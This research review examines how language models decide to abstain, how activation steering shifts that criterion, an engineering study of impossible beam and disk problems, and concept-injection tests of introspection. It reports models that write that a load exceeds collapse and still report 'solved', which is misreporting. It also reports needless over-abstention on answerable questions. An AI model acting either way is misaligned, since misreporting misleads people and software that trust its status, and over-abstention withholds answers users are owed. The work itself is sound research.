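A model that declines to answer a question implicitly reports that its chance of being right is too low. The threshold depends on the costs of each outcome. Suppose a wrong answer costs the user five dollars, abstaining costs one dollar, and a right answer costs nothing. If the model has a 70% chance of being right, answering costs $1.50 on average, so the model should abstain. At 90%, answering costs only 50 cents on average, so it should answer. The threshold is 80%, where answering and abstaining cost the same on average.

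This is an example of Chow's rule, which dates from 1970. If *p* is the chance of being right, the model should answer when

*p* > (cost of an error − cost of silence) / (cost of an error − cost of a right answer)

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) expresses the threshold in terms of the same three costs. This threshold is the boundary in the margin account. The decision depends only on whether *p* is above or below it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 80%, the decision is the same at 88% as at 96%. A model could therefore make every decision correctly even if it couldn't state a calibrated probability.

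Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose including error penalties in test questions. In one version, a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *L* points. The threshold is then *t* = *L* / (1 + *L*), so penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points give thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. Answering with probability *p* of being right gains an average of (*p* − *t*) / (1 − *t*) points over abstaining. At a threshold of 75%, a model that answers with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.2 points on average, while one with a 20% chance loses 2.2. If abstention errors cluster near the threshold, most of them reduce the expected score only slightly.

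The same rule can apply partway through an answer. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) use a model's hidden states to estimate, after each token, the chance that the final answer will be right. The model stops when this chance falls below the reward for abstaining. They prove that with perfect estimates, this never does worse on average than letting the model finish. The estimates in their experiments were imperfect but useful. Phi-3, a small model, solved 16% of olympiad problems when it always answered. When it abstained on 90% of them, 64% of its remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the other methods they tried.

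### Abstaining without a stated cost

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* investigated where models place this threshold when nobody gives them one. In the first of its four phases, four models answered 1,000 factual questions, each with four options and no way to abstain. The researchers measured confidence as the probability each model gave to its chosen option, calibrated using 1,000 other questions. Because they measured confidence before offering a way to abstain, a decision to abstain couldn't affect the measurement.

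The second phase repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option and that it was better to be safe, although every question did have one. GPT-4o had answered 63.7% of the questions correctly in the first phase. In the second, it abstained on 56.6%, and its accuracy on the rest was only slightly higher, at 69.1%. If its answers otherwise stayed the same, about 60% of its abstentions were on questions it had answered correctly before.

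The researchers then fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to each model's decisions:

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^((*C* − *m*) / *w*))

Here *C* is the confidence from the first phase, and *m* is the midpoint, where the model is equally likely to abstain or answer. The softness *w* describes how gradually it switches between the two.

| Model | Abstention rate | Midpoint | Softness |
|---|---|---|---|
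| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 77% | 20 points |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 74.2% | 18 points |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 67.5% | 22 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 38.6% | 18 points |

GPT-4o's midpoint is less certain than the others. The coefficients from a fit that used confidence alone put it near 56%, with almost the same softness. The midpoints show where each model's criterion was under this prompt, but none of them is right or wrong, because the prompt didn't state any penalties.

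### The width of the transition

For the abstention rate to fall from 90% to 10%, confidence must rise by 2 × ln(9) × *w*, or about 4.4 times the softness. That is 88 points for GPT-4o and 79 for Gemma. Neither transition fits on the scale, which spans only 75 points because a model's confidence in its favourite of four options is always at least 25%. At 100% confidence, GPT-4o's curve still predicts abstention 24% of the time. The study illustrates GPT-4o's softness with a band of 10 points on either side of the midpoint, but the fitted abstention rate falls only from 62% to 38% across that band.

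If the spread came from randomness in how a model handles each question, then with a tolerable error rate of 5%, GPT-4o's margin for error would extend 59 points to each side of its midpoint and cover every possible level of confidence.

However, the curve combines decisions about many different questions, not repeated decisions about one. The researchers asked each question once in each phase, and every model except DeepSeek always gave its most likely response. Suppose GPT-4o is equally confident in its answers to 100 questions, but would always abstain on 50 and always answer the other 50. The curve would show a 50% abstention rate at that level of confidence, although none of the decisions was random. A perfectly sharp threshold would also produce a smooth curve if the researchers' measure of confidence differed from the quantity the model uses to decide whether to abstain.

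There is evidence of such a difference. Gemma's first-phase confidence correlated with its second-phase confidence at only 0.58 on questions it answered and 0.40 on questions where it abstained. Its first-phase activations also predicted its later abstentions, with an AUROC of 0.77, after the researchers controlled for its calibrated answer probability and stated confidence.

If this extra information in the activations were about the chance of being right, Gemma's decisions would be better than the curve suggests. But a probe that the researchers trained to read correctness from the activations didn't improve their predictions of abstention (AUROC 0.51). This is weak evidence, because the probe was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. Still, it suggests that a model can treat each question consistently but make different decisions on questions with the same chance of success,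 for reasons unrelated to accuracy. That variation would count as noise in an error curve.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, suggests that some of this variation reflects how ready a model is to commit to an answer. Models first answered questions and stated their confidence, with no mention of abstention. Later they decided whether to show each answer to a user or say "I don't know". In four models without extended reasoning, confidence stated as a verbal label predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUROC. Calibrated answer probabilities showed little or no such difference in most cases.

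A noisy reading compared with a threshold could also produce this gap, because a reading predicts a decision based on it better than it predicts the truth. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that it shared with the answer probability. The remainder still predicted the decision but barely predicted correctness. That result alone doesn't rule out the noisy reading, since random error affecting both the rating and the decision could leave a similar remainder. As further evidence, the model's activations just after an answer already encoded the later decision, in a direction nearly perpendicular to the one for correctness. Under either explanation, stated confidence is a poor measure of distance from an abstention threshold.

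### Moving the criterion

In the third of the experiment's four phases, the researchers intervened on Gemma's activations. They averaged the activations for 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred answering to abstaining, then subtracted the average for 25 questions on which that preference was weak. They added or subtracted a scaled version of this difference while Gemma was given 500 other questions. Without intervention, Gemma abstained on about 28% of them. With the strongest push toward low confidence, it abstained on 66.5% and was correct on 59.2% of those it answered. With the strongest push toward high confidence, it abstained on 7.0% and was correct on 53.7% of those it answered. It therefore answered nearly three times as many questions with only slightly lower accuracy.

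The researchers attribute about two thirds of the effect to a change in confidence and a quarter to a change in the decision rule. These shares are hard to interpret because measuring confidence as they did is almost the same as measuring the decision. They compared the probability of the fifth option with that of the best answer, but Gemma always chose its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the fifth option had the highest probability. Either a stronger internal reading or a lower criterion could produce this result.

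Dong and colleagues could separate the criterion from sensitivity more cleanly, because a fixed rule scored how much each action would help. They found a direction in each model's activations that made it more willing to act, then used distillation to train four models to imitate copies of themselves with this direction added. On new questions, Qwen3-8B's criterion moved from +2.33 to −2.11 on a scale where zero is correct, while the slope of its "yes" rate, which measures sensitivity, changed only from 0.47 to 0.55. The slope did not change significantly in any of the four models, although the data could not rule out a meaningful change in two of them. A random direction of the same size had little effect on the criterion.

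Moving the criterion helped only when it had been misplaced. On the new questions, where all four models had been too reluctant to act, accuracy rose by one to five percentage points. On six other benchmarks, the models became more willing to act in all 23 scored combinations of model and benchmark. Accuracy rose where a model had been too cautious and generally stayed level or fell where it had already been too willing. By contrast, training on the correct answers increased the slope in all four models and raised accuracy by 17 to 24 points, but it also moved the criterion. The gain in sensitivity didn't extend to the other benchmarks.

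When Dong and colleagues tested the distilled models on their reversed questions, most of the shift changed direction, so part of it was a preference for the word "Yes". But on two benchmarks without yes-or-no answers, the distilled versions of two models were more willing to act than versions trained only to favour "Yes", so word preference doesn't explain the whole effect.

### Following a stated threshold

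In the fourth phase, the instructions told each model to estimate its chance of being right, without writing it down, and to answer only if the estimate was above a given threshold between 0% and 100%. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they weighted their own confidence differently. If a model followed the instructions exactly, a one-point rise in confidence would offset a one-point rise in the threshold. In the fitted curves, it offset a rise of 1.80 points for GPT-4o, 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma, so only Gemma underweighted its confidence. Gemma's result also depends on the prompt. Under the original wording, it hardly ever abstained until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%.

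Smaller models may not follow thresholds at all. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of post-training. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With this line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although models should abstain more at a higher threshold.

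Individual decisions were also inconsistent. Models declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a higher one on an average of 13.5% of questions, and on 40% for the worst version. No fixed estimate of the model's chance of being right could justify both decisions. Noise could explain this, or the stated threshold may have changed the model's estimate.

The models may behave this way because they lack a usable estimate of their chance of being right. Moon tested this by showing each model its own answer with a stated probability that it was correct, and asking whether to give it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But even with the extra line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention on ordinary questions by only 3.4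 and 2.6 points. Their partial ability to apply a threshold to a stated probability did not carry over to ordinary questions.

The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, abstained more at higher thresholds. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than a model that always abstains, so fewer than 75% and 90% of their answers, respectively, must have been right. A model that answered only when its true chance of being right was above the threshold would do better on average, so the models were answering questions they should have declined. We can't tell from the scores whether their chance of being right on those questions was just below the threshold or far below it.

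Software, rather than the model, can apply the threshold. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, converted the probability of "yes" into a calibrated chance of being right, and released the answer only if this chance exceeded the threshold. This system answered 46%, 17% and 4% of the questions at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, while the models answered between 7% and 9% when they decided for themselves under the extra line. But the system needs suitable calibration data. When it was calibrated on one set of trivia questions and tested on another with more obscure subjects, it scored worse at a threshold of 75% than always abstaining would have.

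### Where abstention errors fall

If a model switches between answering and abstaining at the stated threshold, its abstention errors should peak there. If it switches elsewhere, most errors should lie between the stated threshold and the switching point. This gap can be very wide when a model does not follow the instruction.

None of these studies plots abstention errors against distance from a stated threshold, but the coefficients from the fourth phase are enough to estimate the curve. The next table gives estimates for an instructed threshold of 70% and a question of average difficulty, leaving out GPT-4o's very small difficulty effect. The error is answering when confidence is below 70% and abstaining when it is above.

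| Calibrated confidence | GPT-4o errors | Gemma errors | DeepSeek errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4% | 11% | 40% |
| 60% | 13% | 22% | 53% |
| Just below 70% | 21% | 30% | 60% |
| Just above 70% | 79% | 70% | 40% |
| 80% | 68% | 61% | 34% |
| 100% | 40% | 42% | 23% |

On each side, errors are most common at the threshold, as the margin account predicts, but the models' criteria are displaced in different directions. GPT-4o and Gemma become more likely to answer than abstain only at about 92% or 93% confidence, so they mostly err by abstaining. DeepSeek switches at about 55% confidence and mostly errs by answering. For a question of average difficulty, the study's coefficients imply that DeepSeek, at 80% confidence, switches at an instructed threshold of about 97%. The study reports a figure of 75.7%, which would make DeepSeek slightly too cautious, but this applies only to a question that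 GPT-4o never answered correctly in 20 runs.

The decline with distance isn't strong evidence alone, because a fitted logistic curve always produces one. But GPT-4o's observed abstention rates closely matched the fitted ones, which suggests a gradual response, unlike the abrupt step that Dong and colleagues found in decisions about tools. The table also measures distance by answer probability, which can miss confident errors. Models do make errors far from the boundary in engineering problems where a solver determines what is possible, accepting some problems that are well past the point of being impossible.

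For GPT-4o and Gemma, mistaken abstentions are not rare even at the top of the confidence scale, and errors this far from the threshold lose more points than errors near it. At a threshold of 70%, abstaining with an 80% chance of being right loses a third of a point on average, while abstaining on a certain answer loses a whole point. Gemma abstains by mistake less often at 100% confidence than at 80%, but it loses about twice as many points per question, 0.42 compared with 0.20.

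## Accepting impossible problems far beyond a known limit

Studies of knowledge and ability usually have to estimate how far a task is from the boundary, for example by using a few dozen attempts at it. In Yang and Wang's beam and disk problems, two solvers compute the boundary, so we know almost exactly how far each problem is from it.

Each beam problem describes a steel beam on three supports, lists its loads, and asks four questions. It also states a load factor, which multiplies the loads. Above a certain factor, the beam collapses. Three of the questions have answers at any load factor. The fourth asks what bending moment remains at the middle support after the loads are raised to the stated factor and then removed. If the stated factor is above the collapse factor, the beam can't carry the loads, so this question has no answer. The disk problems ask similar questions about a turbine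 disk, whose stated test speed may exceed its burst speed. A model must end its reply with one status for the whole problem, "solved" or "cannot solve", and the ordinary prompt doesn't warn that some problems are impossible.

The stated loads were 0.01% to 30% above or below collapse, and the stated speeds were 0.01% to 6% above or below bursting. The solvable problems show whether a model that rejects impossible designs also rejects valid ones. In separate conversations, Yang and Wang asked each model only for the limit, to check whether the violations it missed were too small for its arithmetic to detect. The study took 4,860 calls to 12 models. The size of the stated load or speed barely predicted which problems were impossible (AUC between 0.48 and 0.57), so a model couldn't do well just by distrusting large numbers.

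### Rejection from 0.01% to 30% beyond the limit

The table shows results for eight of the models on the main set of problems, where the impossible designs were at least 0.3% beyond the limit.

| Model | Impossible beams rejected (of 20) | Impossible disks rejected (of 18) | Solvable problems rejected (of 38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 20 | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 20 | 18 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 18 | 17 | 0 |
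| Fable 5.1 | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 19 | 10 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 17 | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol also rejected all 32 impossible designs in a finer set, which included designs as little as 0.01% beyond the limit, and never rejected a solvable one. If these two models have a margin for error on such problems, it is too narrow for this test to measure. GPT-6-Luna's high score on beams means much less, because the model also rejected 15 of the 20 solvable beams.

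Fable 5.1 comes closest to showing a narrow margin. On a dense grid of beam problems, it accepted all six designs that were 0.03% beyond collapse and rejected all six that were 0.1% beyond. But a noisy reading with its criterion at the limit would cause errors on both sides, and Fable rejected none of the 30 solvable beams on the grid. When asked only for the limit, it was off by at most about 0.03%, and usually by less than half that. The switch from accepting to rejecting therefore looks more like the result of a criterion set slightly beyond the limit, as if the model allowed a small tolerance. This tolerance didn't hold in the main set, where Fable accepted five impossible beams, one of them at least 3% beyond collapse.

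Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash made much larger errors. Of the 12 beams that were 3% to 30% beyond collapse, they rejected one, none and two respectively. Gemini gave no answer for five of the 20 impossible beams, and these count as misses. Yet each model solved at least 19 of the 20 solvable beams, and their median error in calculating the limit was at most 0.014%. A 10% violation is about 700 times that size. Even if the noise in a model's reading were a hundred times its median calculation error, the noise model would predict far less than one miss in a billion for beams 10% beyond the limit.

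An ambiguity in the beam text doesn't explain these misses either. The text doesn't specify whether the weaker or the stronger of two steel sections governs at the middle support, but six beams, each 10% or 30% beyond collapse, are impossible either way. Opus 5 and Gemini each rejected one of the six and Opus 4.8 rejected none, while seven other models, including Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-Luna, rejected them all.

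Yang and Wang had expected models to calculate the beam limit more precisely than the disk limit, so if imprecise calculation caused the misses, beams should have been easier to reject. But all three models rejected disks more often. Opus 4.8's disk results do fit the pattern the margin account predicts. It rejected none of the ten disks up to 1% beyond the bursting point and five of the eight at 3% or 6%. This trend is only suggestive after correction for multiple tests. The rise in rejections also spreads over several percentage points, although the model's median error in calculating the burst speed was 0.005%.

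### Replies that state the violation and report "solved"

For one beam in the main set, the collapse factor is 1.701 and the stated load factor is 2.211. The signed margin is 2.211 / 1.701 − 1 = 0.30, so the load is 30% above the collapse load. Opus 5's reply stated that 2.211 "exceeds the plastic collapse factor 1.701", but still reported the problem as "solved" and gave a bending moment of 24.5 kilonewton-metres, calculated as if the beam had reached its collapse state and then been unloaded. The comparison appeared in the reply's "reason" field, which the prompt required only for problems marked "cannot solve".

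Yang and Wang call this combination a status conflict. The three models with the largest misses accepted 74 impossible designs in the main set. Of these replies, 27, all from Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, included a statement that the load or speed was beyond the limit, or a limit lower than the stated value. Another 29 answers fit a changed problem, such as a beam with the stronger section at the middle support. The remaining 18 showed no sign that the model had checked the limit.

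In the changed problems, the models used the stronger section only when it made an impossible beam solvable. On solvable beams, their answers followed the weaker section, as standard theory requires. In one reply, Sonnet 5.5 wrote that it had chosen the larger value because this made the stated load consistent. When Yang and Wang specified the weaker section and stated that the data were exact, Opus 5 stopped making this substitution but still accepted 15 of the 20 impossible beams, including 13 for which it wrote that the load was beyond the limit.

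A fixed text rule produced these classifications, and no person checked them. A second model that wasn't given the rule's labels classified 83 of 94 sampled replies the same way. It matched the rule on all 38 replies that the rule had classed as stating a violation, but in six of them it identified a different number as the limit.

Giving Opus 5 a tool for running Python code didn't resolve the conflict either. With the tool, it accepted 28 of the 38 impossible designs in the main set, the same number as without it. In 22 of those 28 cases, its code had printed a limit below the stated load or speed.

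Other work had already found models answering questions whose flaws they could identify. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) tested five reasoning models on mathematics problems made unanswerable, for example by deleting key information, and examined whether models that failed to decline could recognize the defect. But a problem with a missing number has no measurable distance from being answerable, so such tests can't distinguish errors just past the limit from errors far beyond it.

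### Asking only whether the design is feasible

Yang and Wang then wrote 40 new beam problems and 40 new disk problems, half of them impossible. They stated in every problem that the data were exact, and they specified the weaker section in every beam problem. In one version, they asked models for full answers and told them to report "cannot solve" if any requested quantity had no valid value. In another, they asked only whether the beam could carry the stated load without collapsing or the disk could run at the stated speed without bursting.

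When asked only whether a design was feasible, Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which received only the beams, rejected all 20. Neither model rejected a solvable design. When giving full answers under the explicit instruction, Opus 5 accepted 21 of the same 40 impossible designs, and Gemini accepted six of its 20 and gave no answer to another six. The next table shows how many of the five impossible beams at each distance the models rejected.

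| Distance beyond collapse | Opus 5, full answer | Gemini, full answer | Each model, feasibility only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 10% | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 30% | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The last column shows that, when asked directly, both models separated beams 0.03% above collapse from beams 0.03% below it without a mistake. This undermines reading the full-answer columns as evidence for a margin for error, even though most of the misses there are close to the limit. An error curve drawn from the full answers alone would have suggested that the models couldn't distinguish these cases.

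This result also supports the stronger conclusion that the misses at 10% and 30% were failures to act on a judgment, which the margin principle doesn't address. Margin errors occur when a subject can't tell which side of a boundary it is on. Opus 5 could tell, and it stated which side in many accepted replies, but this didn't determine the status it reported.

The case is weaker for Gemini. None of its 11 accepted replies to the new beams, across two full-answer formats, included the collapse factor. Its answers to the feasibility question came from a separate conversation, so they show only what it could work out when asked. Gemini may never have compared the load with the limit while giving a full answer. That would be a failure to check rather than a margin error, since the model could make the comparison reliably.

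GPT-6-Luna, which received only the disks, seems to have had more trouble with the feasibility judgment itself. When asked only about feasibility, it rejected 14 of the 20 impossible disks, and three of the six it accepted were 3% or 6% beyond the bursting limit. In full answers, it rejected at least half of the solvable disks, often citing the problem's difficulty or asserting a wrong limit.

### What moves the reported status

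If a model's readings are accurate but its criterion is displaced, a change in incentives could remove the errors without causing false rejections. Yang and Wang saw something like this with the disks when they told models that a right answer would earn one point, a wrong answer would lose nine, and "cannot solve" would score zero. Opus 4.8 went from rejecting five of the 18 impossible disks to rejecting all of them, and Opus 5 went from nine to all 18. Neither rejected a solvable disk. But they still rejected only six and seven of the 20 impossible beams, respectively, and another model, Haiku 5.5, began rejecting 16 of the 20 solvable beams. The prompt also draws attention to the option of declining, so the penalty may not explain the whole effect.

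Models may accept the beams because a single status covers all four questions, so rejecting the impossible fourth question means withholding three answers that they can give correctly. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which models answer the solvable part of an invalid question and ignore the rest. For example, a question might falsely equate two ways of treating metal and then ask for an explanation of enthalpy, which a model can give without mentioning the error.

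Yang and Wang tested this explanation in two ways. On the original beams, rewording the rule for the single status raised Opus 5's rejections from three to ten of 20, and giving each answer its own status raised them by only four more, to 14. On the new disks, separate statuses lowered its rejections from 11 to eight. Yang and Wang also varied how many valid answers a rejection would sacrifice. The explanation predicts that Opus 5 would reject fewer impossible beams as this number rose from zero to three, but its rejections rose from 14 to 18 of 20. Preserving valid answers therefore doesn't explain its behaviour well.

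### "Solved" as a self-report

The boundary in these problems is external to the model. Whether a beam collapses is a fact about steel, and a wrong belief about it would be an ordinary engineering error. The self-report is the status, which gives little detail because the model reports only whether it has solved the problem. "Solved" could mean that the model completed a calculation under assumptions it had disclosed, though this is less plausible for the new designs, where the instructions said exactly when to report "cannot solve". An engineer who read the whole reply would often see what was wrong, but software that reads only the status would not.

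"Cannot solve" is ambiguous too, since it covers both impossible problems and problems that are too hard for the model. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, distinguish the two and report that current models often conflate them. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, found that the label matters, using 30 pairs of mechanics problems. When they replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, Opus 4.8 rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from nine. It also solved fewer of the valid versions, 19 instead of 24.

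Results at the smallest distances in the beam and disk study need particular caution. Rounding in the printed numbers could make every main-set beam up to 3% beyond collapse solvable, so accepting one might be a reasonable engineering judgment. Yang and Wang found that beams 10% or more beyond collapse stayed impossible at every combination of rounding extremes they tried. Fable's step between 0.03% and 0.1% may therefore reflect how it reads data, but rounding can't explain the large misses by Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini.

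Rejection rates can also change between runs of the same test. On the 30 earlier pairs, Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 impossible problems in three runs, but only 12 in a fourth run about a day later with the same prompts. It solved 28 of the valid versions in that run, compared with 29 in the first, so its ability to do the calculations had barely changed. The provider may have altered the model between runs, or the model's reporting may vary more than the first three runs showed.

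## Detecting implanted concepts at different strengths

In concept injection, the researcher creates the state that the model has to report. The boundary is inside the model, just as it is inside the woman in the dawn example. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey 2026, first published in 2025) used this method to test Claude models, and most later studies adapt its procedure.

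### How concept injection works

To make a vector for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded one layer's activations at the last token before the reply. He did the same for 100 unrelated words, averaged the results, and subtracted this average from the activations for bread. The subtraction removes what the requests have in common and leaves a direction associated with bread. He made vectors for 50 words this way.

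The test prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half of the trials. It then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. Starting just before this question and continuing at every token through the model's reply, software multiplies the vector by the injection strength and adds it to the activations at the same layer. In control trials, the model receives the same text without an injection. Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers spread through each model.

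Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, claimed to detect an injected thought before any mention of the concept, and named the right concept. The order mattered because an injected vector makes a model more likely to write about its concept, and a model that has already done so could infer the injection by reading its own words. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything, said its mental state felt like its typical "amphitheaters", noticed the odd word, and only then reported an injection, which anyone reading the transcript could also have inferred.

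The yes-or-no question serves a similar purpose. A model asked what it is thinking about might begin "I am thinking about" and continue with "bread" only because the vector makes that word more likely. The vector for bread doesn't directly make "yes" more likely, so the injection has to affect the answer in some other way.

### Results for Claude Opus 4.1

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. Strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well. None of the publicly released models Lindsey tested reported an injection in 100 control trials, which suggests an underlying false-alarm rate below about 3%. These models all predate Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figures may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

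At low strengths, Opus 4.1 usually denied detecting an injected concept. At high strengths, the concept dominated the reply. After an injection of "vegetables", for example, the model wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me", and still stronger injections produced garbled text. The injection also influenced some denials. With "ocean" injected, the model wrote that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm.

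Detection depended on the vector's direction as well as its length. Random vectors had no effect on the reports until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then the model detected only 9 in 100. But at strength 4, the model detected reversed concept vectors, which have no obvious meaning, about as often as ordinary ones.

### Misses, false alarms and the noise model

With the boundary at a strength of zero, misses at low strength are errors close to the boundary, as the margin account predicts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives detection rates at two strengths for Gemma 3 27B, which detected 10.8% of injections at strength 2 and 38.2% at strength 4, with no false alarms. If we assume that the average reading rises in proportion to strength, the noise model fits these two rates when

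P("yes") = Φ(0.47 × strength − 2.17)

Two rates are just enough to determine this formula's two parameters, so the fit is not evidence for the formula. It can only be tested by its predictions at other strengths. It predicts false alarms on 1.5% of control trials, close to the observed rate of zero, and detection of 94% of injections at strength 8. But Gemma's rate of both detecting and naming the concept was highest at strength 4.

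A fall in success at high strength is the opposite of what the margin account predicts, but it is weak evidence against the account because a strong injection damages the system that writes the report. A strong injection can also make a model report an injected concept as something it sees. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) found this in *Did I See It or Think It?*, which tested models that process both images and text. They asked each model what it saw, whether a thought had been injected, and what that thought was. They scaled each injected vector to a fixed fraction of the length of the activations it was added to. When Gemma 3 27B was looking at a blank grey image, it usually missed injections at 10% of that length and detected 44.7% of them at 20%. At 40% or more, injections could disrupt the format of the answer. Gemma reported none of the injected concepts as visible in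 the image at 10%, 22.7% of them at 20%, and 51% at 40%. Increasing the strength therefore moves an injection towards the boundary between thinking of something and seeing it, even as it moves away from the boundary between nothing and something.

In the same experiment, Gemma reported an injection in only 3 of 972 control trials. With a detection rate of 44.7%, this gives a *d′* of about 2.6. If the noise is equal in both conditions, a criterion halfway between their means would classify about 90% of injections and 90% of controls correctly. Under this assumption, most of the misses come from a criterion far above that midpoint, and few from an inability to tell the two conditions apart.

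A displaced criterion doesn't explain why models miss some concepts at strengths where they detect others. Part of the variation among the 500 concepts in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* may come from the vectors' lengths, which averaged 4,664 with a standard deviation of 982. But detection also varies between concepts when the vectors have the same relative length. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues sampled five replies for each of 150 concepts, and Gemma detected and named the concept in 32.1% of the replies. If that chance were the same for every concept, we would expect Gemma to detect and name about 128 of them at least once, but it did so for only 70.

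The concepts that are easiest to detect also differ between models. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", while Gemma tended to detect concrete things.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also looked for a quantity that would order the concepts. The researchers averaged the vectors of rarely detected concepts and, separately, those of often detected concepts, then injected mixtures along the line between the two averages. Detection rose in an S-shaped curve, as the noise model predicts, and reached 50% slightly beyond the average of the often detected concepts. However, the researchers used detection rates to define the line, so position along it isn't independent of the self-report. Position also leaves out much of what affects detection. Giving often detected concepts a rarely detected concept's position on the line lowered their detection rate from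 66.1% to 39.0%, but keeping their position and exchanging the rest of their vectors also lowered it, to 44.4%.

Context also affects the results. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues replaced the grey image with a picture of an unrelated object, Gemma's detection rate at the same layer and strength fell from 44.7% to 15.3%. With a reworded prompt and no injection, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of object pictures, naming associations such as "temptation" for an apple. Gemma made no false claims in control trials numbered 1 to 10 in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, but the label "Trial 30" reliably led it to report apples. The near-absence of false alarms therefore depends on the prompt.

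### Detecting an injection and naming it

Lindsey's measure of success combines detecting an injection, where the boundary is between injection and no injection, with identifying the concept, where the boundary is between one concept and another. The next table gives results for the six models that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested. For the last column, the researchers made the same injection but asked only for the first word that came to mind.

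| Model | Reports an injected concept | Reports a random vector | Reports and names the concept | Names it as first word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.7% | 0% | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.0% | 0% | 6.0% | 10.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.0% | 21.3% | 5.3% | Did not follow the prompt |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7% | 0% | 0.7% | 21.3% |

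Qwen3-VL-8B reported most injections but almost never named the injected concept. Gemma was the only model that named the concept more often when asked about injected thoughts than when asked for any word.

If naming errors came from a margin, wrong guesses should be close in meaning to the injected concept, such as "lake" for "ocean". *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* did not find this pattern in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, across 821 concepts. "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common one. Wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant words, regardless of the injected concept. This looks more like an error floor, with the models giving a default answer when they cannot identify the concept.

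Other experiments in the study separate detection from naming more directly. When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen's detection rate hardly changed, but it mentioned the right concept much less often, especially after injections in later layers. Qwen's first word often showed whether it had detected anything, while wrong guesses at the concept came about 12 words in and right ones after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. The researchers conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying it, and that the right word appears later because the continuing injection pushes the text towards it.

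Gemma's results fit this conclusion less well, since under the same continuing injection it produced the right word ten times as often when the question was about thoughts. But a model that has just said "yes" has to name something, so the two prompts differ in more than whether they ask for introspection. The question "Is anything there?" tests the margin account better, because a model may name the concept correctly while relying little on any reading of its own state.

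### Shifts towards "yes"

An injection could also make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. They injected concepts at the tokens of one sentence, asked the model whether it detected a thought there, and measured how far the injection raised its score for "YES" relative to "NO". For injections at the first layer, detection accuracy on this measure rose from 59.5% at strength 1 to 94.1% at strength 2 and 97.3% at strength 5. Errors became rarer with distance from the boundary, as the margin account predicts.

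They then made the same injections before questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At the first layer and strength 5, the relative score for "YES" rose by 3.19 when the question was about injected thoughts and by 3.22 when it was a factual question with the answer "no". Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. The apparent detection was therefore entirely a general shift towards "yes". Without an injection, "NO" led by 3.96, so a rise of 3.19 leaves it ahead on average and usually wouldn't have changed the model's answer. The accuracy figures look high because they count any rise above the model's usual preference.

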